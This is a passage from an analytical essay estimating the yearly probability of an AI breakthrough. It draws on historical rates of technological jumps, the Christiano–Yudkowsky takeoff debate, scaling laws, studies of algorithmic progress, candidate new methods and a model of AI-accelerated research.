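This is a better starting point than any single row of the Lindy table because it doesn't change drastically after each new event. But three events are very little data. A rate of one event every 20 years or one every two years could have produced three in 16 years. The standard 90% interval for the rate puts the yearly chance between 5% and 38%.

The choice of list matters almost as much:

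| Events counted | Number | Years | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All after 1967 | 4 | 59 | 7% |
| All after 2010 | 3 | 16 | 17% |
| After 2010, with the transformer and ChatGPT as one event | 2 | 16 | 12% |
| After 2010, with GPT-3 added | 4 | 16 | 22% |
| All after 2017 | 2 | 9 | 20% |

There is a decent case for the third row, because Alexander dates the transformer by its invention but chatbots by their arrival as a product, even though ChatGPT was also the first commercial success built on a transformer. Someone who dates everything by its effect on the public would count the two as one event. There is also a case for a longer list, because Alexander includes only discoveries that led to language models. He leaves out the image generators of 2022 and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The next breakthrough could also come from outside language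 model research.

Hindsight affects the list too. A forecaster using the same list at the end of 2021 would have counted one event in 11 years and put the chance for 2022 at 9%. In practice that forecaster would have had a different list, because nobody could yet know that training on human feedback would matter more than the other ideas of the time. Recent entries are the least certain, and reasoning models, which look like a landmark after two years, may seem a minor development by 2040.

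The gaps between the events after 2010 shrank from seven years to five and then to two. Breakthroughs may be speeding up, or people may only remember more of the recent ones. The pattern is also weak evidence of a speed-up because three gaps of random length fall in decreasing order one time in six.

The rate of breakthroughs may change over time. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones are harder to find, but fields also attract more researchers. Alexander thinks these effects usually cancel, leaving a roughly constant time between advances. He expects AI to advance faster than that because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will start to contribute. If the current rate were twice the average since 2010, the yearly chance of a breakthrough would be 31%. If the rate had halved because the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighed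 the growth of the field, the chance would be 9%. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to choose between these figures, which is a reason to stay near 17%.

All of these estimates concern new methods. The capability rule can be applied to only three years, and none of them passed. The ECI rose at about 1.7 times its earlier pace in 2024, 1.0 times in 2025 and 1.3 times in 2026 as of November. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for short records, estimates the chance as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), which here is 1/5, or 20%. That figure comes mostly from the formula, which gives 50% when there are no data. The true chance is probably lower, and a longer record from other technologies helps show how much lower.

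### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The researchers collected inventions that people thought had caused a jump and found historical data on some measure of each. At every new data point, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new level had arrived. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by two a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the new level arrived 95 years early.

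They recorded only jumps of more than ten years and classed jumps of at least 100 years as large. They judged by eye whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| | More than 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and a clear break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

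The ten events in the last column include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates the average frequency of such jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year.

That figure is far below 17%, mainly because it counts much larger jumps. The capability rule requires two years of progress in one year, which AI Impacts would count as a one-year jump and ignore. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, even a ten-year jump would put the ECI 140 points above its trend. By comparison, the ECI rose about 55 points in total from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the leading model of November 2026.

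AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in either of its two AI trends, but both may contain jumps large enough to matter here. The first trend was in image recognition. A network called AlexNet, which won the main competition in 2012 and helped make deep learning popular, was a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend covered only two years of results. The second was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so smooth that Grace found a point in 2008 eye-catching for being four years ahead of the trend. A four-year jump within a single year would easily pass the capability rule. One such jump in 34 years is a frequency of about 3% a year, although a single board game is a poor guide to AI in general.

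The sample also makes jumps look too common, because the researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) says on its methodology page that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that they are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, with a guess that closer study would confirm about a third of those jumps as large and clear. That would be four technologies, or 8%, compared with 32% of the trends that AI Impacts studied, and even 8% may be too high, according to the essay.

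The result can also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. On an exponential curve, it was around 400 years early. But a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a certain date, fits the sizes of British warships better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same problem affects AI, where several accelerating curves fit the recent scores about equally well.

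Broad measures of performance jumped much less often than measures of a single feature. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The ECI is a broad measure, so its pace should double less often than scores on a single benchmark suddenly rise, and the results of 2026 fit this pattern.

Grace also found that famous inventions often caused no measurable jump. Penicillin, for example, caused none in American deaths from syphilis. It doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug, but it was far less unpleasant to take, so more people completed the treatment. ChatGPT had a similar advantage over earlier language models. A base rate of jumps in performance would miss both, so it doesn't work for the criterion on use.

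Faster progress often follows a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but Epoch AI's results for reasoning models also show both a higher level and a faster pace.

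Jumps can also be rare and still account for a notable share of progress. Suppose a trend runs for 1,000 years at a steady pace and has one jump worth 100 years. The chance of the jump in any given year is 0.1%, but the jump supplies 100 of the 1,100 years' worth of progress, or 9%. In the AI Impacts data, large and clear jumps supplied about 14% of all progress. Jumps therefore matter much more for forecasting how AI will reach a particular level than for forecasting what will happen next year.

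### Gradual or sudden progress

Historical frequencies help only if AI resembles the other technologies. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about this in an exchange in late 2021. They were discussing the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world, a much bigger change than that of 2022, but their arguments also apply to smaller jumps.

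Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles in one year. Doubling currently takes about 25 years. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely useful system, someone will build a slightly worse one that people will already pay for. Companies look hard for profitable improvements, so they rarely leave a cheap and very valuable one unused for long. Big jumps happen mostly in areas where few people were trying. He thinks AlphaGo was a surprise because too few people had worked on computer Go to fill in the intermediate steps, and he expects fewer such surprises as investment grows. He thinks the same argument applies to self-improving AI, because systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it.

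Yudkowsky rejects the inference that similar technologies have similar effects. In the transcript of the exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he asks which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not slightly slower aeroplanes. In some processes, a tiny change that crosses a threshold has a very large effect. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron releases on average k new ones. If k is 0.999, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, only 0.2% higher, the reaction can grow without limit.

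Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but almost no technology. A fairly small change to the brain made people capable in many fields at once, including nuclear physics, for which evolution never prepared them. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, so a large and easy improvement could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are selecting for usefulness and would find such an improvement sooner. Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows such improvements exist. Investment may make people look for them, but it doesn't guarantee that useful partial versions will come first.

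Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, while overall progress stays smooth because a new method takes over as the old one fades. If he is right, a new method can be a breakthrough without moving the index off its trend. The 17% figure for new methods would then be compatible with a much lower chance of a trend break.

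Christiano has the better argument about a broad index over the coming year. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of more than $130 billion, so AI is now a field where people are trying to fill in the gaps. Yudkowsky has the better argument about particular abilities, because a smooth index doesn't show at what score a system will become able to do research mathematics or break into a browser. Neither man was certain, and Christiano gave a sudden takeoff a chance of about one in three.

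Gradual progress can also be fast enough to matter within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, without a sudden jump. Progress like that could meet the criteria for use and expert forecasts without a new discovery.

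### How evidence changes the starting figure

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected steady progress for a while. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

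Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the simplest calculation, someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had succeeded, an outcome Christiano had put at 92% and Yudkowsky at 84%, Christiano would have gained only about 10%. Christiano agreed that doubling was too strong in practice, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for a small update. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved, so the medal depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

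The same calculation applies to signs of a coming breakthrough. At a base rate of 17%, 100 one-year periods would include 17 with a breakthrough and 83 without. If a sign, such as a particular kind of research result, appears before 60% of the breakthrough years and 30% of the others, it will appear about 10 times before a breakthrough and 25 times before an ordinary year. A forecaster who sees the sign should therefore raise the probability to 10 out of 35, or 29%, and one who looks for it and finds nothing should lower the probability to about 10%.

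Only the ratio between 60% and 30% matters when the sign appears. In general, the odds after seeing it equal the odds before multiplied by that ratio, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. From 17%, a sign has to be about five times as common before breakthroughs to make one as likely as not. The starting figure matters just as much:

| Starting probability | After a sign twice as common before breakthroughs | After a sign half as common before breakthroughs |
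|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 3% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 17% | 29% | 9% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 31% | 47% | 18% |

The ratio is hard to estimate because there have been only three breakthroughs since 2010, too few to measure how often a sign came before them. A forecaster therefore has to argue for a ratio from how AI research works. Past forecasts can't settle it yet either, since Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A sign that appears almost every year, such as a laboratory leader promising a breakthrough, has a ratio close to one and should hardly change the estimate.

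Several signs together can change the estimate a lot, but only if they are independent. Two independent signs that each double the odds would raise a probability of 17% to 45%. Increases in chip spending and in the size of training runs are not independent, because the spending pays for the larger runs. Once a forecaster has counted the spending, the larger runs add little evidence.

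## More computing power and new methods as evidence

Forecasters who expect a breakthrough usually point to a coming increase in compute, as the bank Morgan Stanley did, or to a promising new method. Both deserve some weight, but compute grows and researchers publish promising methods every year.

### What tenfold compute buys

The Chinchilla scaling law gives a numerical answer. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate it, lists the values that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted:

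L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. No model can get a loss below 1.6934, so only the other two terms, called the reducible loss, can shrink.

Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations. On a fixed budget, the best N is the one at which shifting a little compute from model size to text would gain as much on one term as it loses on the other. At that balance, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.155, so ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70. Starting from the budget that DeepMind spent on Chinchilla, the formula gives:

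| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.224 | 1.918 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 116 billion | 8.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.850 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 333 billion | 29 trillion | 0.110 | 1.803 |

(Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters, because the team also estimated the best size in other ways.)

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% but the total loss by only 3.5%. The replication found significantly different values for two of the five constants, and the reducible loss falls by 34% with its exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting the models' parameters. The prediction for loss is therefore fairly reliable, at least near the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

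Ability is much harder to predict than loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens need no reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model's probability for those answers rises from 1% to 90%. The model has gone from nearly useless to dependable on such problems, yet its average loss has fallen by only ln(90)/1000, or 0.0045. That is about a fifteenth of the fall from a tenfold increase in compute. The loss can also fall a good deal because a model predicts punctuation and turns of phrase better, which few users would notice.

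Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The past trend in capabilities already includes increases of that size, so only growth well above fivefold a year would be a reason to expect a break in the trend.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's releases in 2025 were a good test of whether compute can signal a breakthrough in advance. In February the company released GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* checked whether the extra compute had the expected effect by predicting GPT-4.5's benchmark scores from the relationship between compute and scores in eight text-only Llama 3 models. Meta had released these models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so they differed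 mainly in compute rather than method. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction.

The scaling trend held, but there was no breakthrough. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), below the 142.3 that OpenAI's o1 had reached two months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

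GPT-5 followed in August and set an ECI record of 150, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, and Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to new training for reasoning. Laboratories had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Reasoning training let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model's pretraining cost falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million.

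OpenAI could have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at OpenAI came entirely from later training.

A forecast based only on the size of the final training run would have overestimated GPT-4.5 and underestimated GPT-5. Epoch AI's rough figures put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Laboratories find new methods through experiments, so total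 compute spending is probably a better indicator than the size of any single run. But it rises nearly every year, so forecasters can't use it alone to predict which year will be exceptional.

The final training run may become informative again. By one estimate, laboratories have been increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. That pace can't last, so Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

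### Comparing methods by compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare a new method with an increase in compute by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given score and the new one needs 10²³, the gain is 10. A laboratory with such a method can reach the loss in the next row down of the table above without buying more chips.

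*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses this unit to compare techniques that developers add after the main training, such as web browsing, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The team reviewed published results and ran no new experiments. Fine-tuning a model for such a technique typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a model can improve a lot without a visible rise in spending beforehand.

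Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training is also about 10, though it varies with the benchmark. Whether that is exceptional depends on how fast methods normally improve. Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better methods and data together cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also found a median of about tenfold by comparing individual models, but their results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they consider that approach unreliable.

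If software progress is tenfold a year, reasoning training added about one extra year of it. That would not quite double the overall pace, since bigger training runs also contribute. The ECI grew at about 1.7 times its earlier pace in 2024, which is consistent with this estimate, but the ranges are so wide that many other explanations would fit too. The estimate does suggest that a single method would need a somewhat larger effect than the biggest one since ChatGPT to pass the capability rule.

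### Where past gains came from

A gain measured on a small model may be quite different on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* because the known improvements in algorithms looked far too small to account for the gains in an influential earlier estimate. That estimate held that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

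They began with a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total gain stayed below 100-fold even with other researchers' estimates for better data and a few changes that the team couldn't test.

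The researchers then trained both kinds of network at several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the team arrived at this breakdown:

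| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

On this account, two changes supplied 88% of the progress, and both look much less impressive in small experiments. This makes a breakthrough harder to spot early, because a method that looks ordinary in a university's test may prove as important as the transformer, and only someone with a very large budget can find out. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even do worse than older ones at small scale but better at large scale.

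The main weakness is the extrapolation. Commenting on an earlier version, Epoch AI pointed out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions extend five or more orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction and found that the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The exact factor of 352 is much less certain. The researchers also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since far fewer people have worked on scaling LSTMs.

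A later experiment shows how much the answer depends on what researchers compare. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* took one published model design and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. Better text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while better designs helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Every design was already a transformer, so this fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that changes after 2017 brought only small gains. The experiment was small, and the paper notes that model research mattered mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing.

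Both results weaken the common argument that fast measured progress in efficiency shows a steady supply of new ideas. If an old idea helps more at larger scale, researchers who compare each year's models with an LSTM will measure rapid improvement for as long as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Better data is real progress, but it mostly comes from many rounds of filtering and testing, which are more likely to sustain a trend than to break it.

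### From idea to effect

A new idea takes years to change what the public can use, so a forecast for the next twelve months is largely about ideas that already exist. The methods behind ChatGPT and the first reasoning model had these delays:

| Method | First demonstration | Product that made it matter | Delay | What the public knew a year before the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | GPT-3 wrote fluent text, and larger models had a lower loss |
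| Human feedback on a model's behaviour | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | It improved summaries and simulated robots |
| Chain of thought | January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2 years 8 months | Asking large models for written steps improved their answers |

In November 2021, an attentive observer could have listed every main ingredient of ChatGPT. But nobody outside OpenAI could know that human feedback would work across the full range of users' requests, because OpenAI published the InstructGPT results only in early 2022. Even then, no research paper could have shown how large the public's response would be.

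Chain of thought was harder to forecast. In September 2023 the prompting method was well known, but it was not obvious that training a model to reason at length would help about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute. The original method also worked only in large enough models, so tests on small ones would have missed it, as Gundlach and colleagues' results would suggest.

The delays are easy to trace now that the successful ideas are known, but in 2021 or 2022 many other ideas would have seemed as good. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors and researchers, made nine forecasts in 2022 for the following year. None mentioned a chat assistant. One was that DeepMind would build a model like Gato but about ten times as large. No such model appeared in public, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists all the past forecasts with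 their grades.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the next delay may be shorter because laboratories already have the compute to test an idea at full scale. If he is right, a method unknown one December could be in a product by the next. In the three cases above, at least the basic idea was public well over a year ahead, which is a reason to look closely at the ideas now in circulation.

### Present candidates

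Continual learning is the most discussed candidate. Epoch AI tests something close to it with EBR-bench, in which a model plays the obscure board game *Earthborne Rangers* many times, takes notes, and tries to do better in its last few attempts. A skilled player can achieve nearly all 21 objectives.

In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that models' scores stayed roughly flat over 30 attempts. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 played somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started at a higher level. When Epoch gave the models an expert's strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes were not the only problem. The models also made avoidable tactical mistakes and kept returning to the same few decks of cards.

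Three months later, the results had changed. Epoch now measures learning by comparing a model's best score after eight practice games with its score after none. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports a gain of five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and gains of two to three for other leading models. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. It did this by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. The best human player in Epoch's study had found the same trick.

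These gains are evidence of progress in continual learning, but only weak evidence of a new method, because the models learn only by writing notes and summaries for themselves while their parameters stay fixed. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, concluded in July that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but gives the models a poor chance to show it. Epoch accepted part of the criticism. The speed of the gains still suggests that a flat result may not be a lasting limit.

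A result outside games would be stronger evidence than one in a game. The State of AI Report has an open forecast that by 2027 an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model. That would be useful to businesses whatever the mechanism, and hard to achieve by memorising one trick.

World models are a less clear candidate. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an agent's actions, so the agent can test a plan before carrying it out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, believes that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence and that world models are a better route. The State of AI Report had already forecast in 2021 that agents using world models built with transformers would surpass human performance in rich game environments. A year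 later it graded this a hit but cited only "progress in this direction" by two projects, a standard by which almost any year would seem to bring a breakthrough in world models.

The third candidate is an undisclosed method at Safe Superintelligence, which is run by Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and former chief scientist of OpenAI. The company has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Sutskever told a reporter, "We've identified a mountain that's different from what I was working on." Toews, in *10 AI Predictions For 2026*, expected details to leak during 2026 and lead the big laboratories to change their plans, but admitted that nobody outside the company had any idea what the method was.

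Sutskever's confidence is stronger evidence than most people's because of his record. Still, the founder of a research company would probably make such a claim whether or not the method was about to work, and his investors are betting on a chance of success over many years. The announcement should therefore change a single-year forecast by a percentage point or two at most.

### What would make a paper strong evidence

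Papers claiming better methods appear every week, so a single one is almost no evidence of a coming breakthrough. A forecaster needs results that would be rare in a year without a breakthrough.

A useful paper compares the new method with the old one at equal compute, with both tuned equally carefully. Researchers tend to spend more effort on their own method, and tuning the old one carefully can remove an advantage that the field has believed in for years. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, a simple procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. Researchers had long thought it much worse than Adam, the standard choice, for training transformers, but a 2025 paper found that the gap was very small with the right settings.

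The gain should also hold, or preferably grow, over several model sizes. Suppose one method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 at every size, while another has a gain of 1.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP that doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute. Both have a gain of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but if the patterns continued to 10²⁶, the first method's gain would still be 3 and the second's would be 24. Such patterns often don't continue, so testing three or four sizes is much better than testing two, and one test at 10²² FLOP is more informative than several at 10¹⁷.

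Independent replication matters even for famous results from excellent laboratories. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most new compute on larger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice two years later. Later researchers traced the error partly to the original experiments' use of small models. A team that repeats an experiment with its own code and data can find such a problem before the industry builds on the result.

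The most convincing sign is that rival laboratories adopt the method in their main models, because they have tested it at a scale nobody else can afford. But this evidence comes late. The breakthrough in reasoning models had already happened by the time Google and DeepSeek showed their own.

A forecaster therefore has to act on weaker evidence or wait too long. As a rough judgement, a method that passes the tests for equal compute and several sizes might be twice as likely to appear before a breakthrough as before an ordinary year, which would raise a starting probability of 17% to 29%. If an independent team also replicated the result at large scale, the combined evidence might justify a factor of five instead of two, which would raise the probability to about 50%. None of the candidates above has public results that meet even the lower standard.

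### Whether a new idea is needed

Sutskever divides the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. Like LeCun, he thinks the present approach will level off before it reaches the most advanced AI. The results of Gundlach and colleagues give this view some support, because one design change accounted for most of the efficiency gains they could explain, while years of later refinements added little.

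Alexander draws a different conclusion. He thinks new methods have mattered because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more compute. Language models still improve with scale, so laboratories have no reason to risk switching to a replacement. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then progress will resume from where it stopped. On this view, the best forecast extends the current trend, whether or not a new method arrives.

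The events of 2024 and 2025 don't quite fit either account. Pretraining was still working when laboratories turned to reasoning models, since GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected for its compute. They switched because the new training produced more improvement for the same money. A new method can therefore arrive without a crisis, and it can speed up progress as well as sustain it, which Alexander's account leaves out. But the ECI kept rising through 2026 with methods mostly known before the year began, which counts against the idea that progress had to wait for a new age of research.

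Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that laboratories pay a whole industry of suppliers to build practice tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that training these skills one by one would make little sense if a system that learns on the job as people do were close. This is a fair reason to doubt that the laboratories expect continual learning very soon. It isn't decisive, because a company might spend heavily on skills that earn money this year while a small team works on something to replace them.

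The disagreement is narrower than it seems for a one-year forecast, because knowing whether AGI needs a new idea does little to help predict when one will arrive. The coming year could be ordinary even if Sutskever and LeCun are right that current methods will eventually level off. If Alexander is right that scaling will continue, a cheaper way to train models could still double the pace for a year.

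### What laboratories keep secret

The people best placed to foresee a breakthrough rarely publish what they know. In 2018 the State of AI Report forecast that a major research institution would stop publishing key work, and a year later it judged the forecast correct, partly because OpenAI had held back GPT-2. More recently, Epoch AI couldn't estimate a trend for progress in reasoning training, the main source of recent gains, because too few laboratories disclose how much compute they use for it.

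Secrecy makes public signs less reliable as well as fewer, because laboratories have more reason to hide a method that works than one that doesn't. In the earlier illustration, a sign appeared before 60% of breakthrough years and 30% of ordinary ones, so seeing it doubled the odds of a breakthrough. If laboratories keep half of the true signs secret and none of the false ones, the sign appears in public before 30% of both kinds of year, and an outsider who sees it has no reason to change their forecast.

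For the same reason, a year with few notable papers is weak evidence that no breakthrough is coming. Tests such as EBR-bench can detect an unpublished method through its effects, but only after a laboratory has released a model that uses it or let outsiders test one before release, so they give a few weeks' warning instead of a year's.

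## AI systems that speed up AI research as evidence

A laboratory can also speed up without finding a new method, if its AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. It can measure this speedup before it releases anything, which may give earlier warning than a public test. The strongest evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thought AI was probably the main reason. Even that pace, if it held steady, would fall just short of the capability rule in 2027.

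### The feedback loop

Better systems do more research, and more research produces better systems. Whether this loop speeds up or runs down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. A simple growth equation shows why:

growth rate of A = k × R / A^β

- A is the quality of the laboratory's methods, counted by how much it can do with a given amount of compute.
- R is its research effort.
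- β is a measure of how much harder the next improvement becomes as methods get better.
- k is a constant.

While people do all the research, R grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. If AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R would grow in proportion to A, because better methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. The equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(1 − β)

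The returns parameter is r = 1/β, the number of times methods double for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the acceleration sustains itself. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady. If r is below 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the research. Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
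|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r = 2, the doublings come so quickly that A would become infinite after about 41 months. That can't happen, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow the process first.

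### Compute, experiments and human judgement

The table assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere. Research can speed up a good deal before that happens, as METR (2026) pointed out in May when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing this. But the work that AI hasn't sped up limits the gain. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding becomes s times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/s). The factor is 1.6 when coding is four times as fast, and it can never exceed 2.

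Under those assumptions the amount of code couldn't more than double either, yet Anthropic reported an eightfold rise. Its researchers must therefore be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. In a July analysis of the figure, METR (2026) found that it fits two quite different situations. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster while extra code is worth little, or it may have sped up much less while extra code is worth a lot. Kwa, a METR researcher who modelled the same eightfold rise, warned that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A comment on his post describes a team that can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

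Experiments also need chips, and a laboratory with faster researchers doesn't automatically have more of them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress only about 1.2 times. This is roughly what one gets by raising productivity to the power 0.39. If that relation holds at higher values, which is a large assumption, it gives:

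| Estimate of researchers' productivity with AI | Factor | Implied speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
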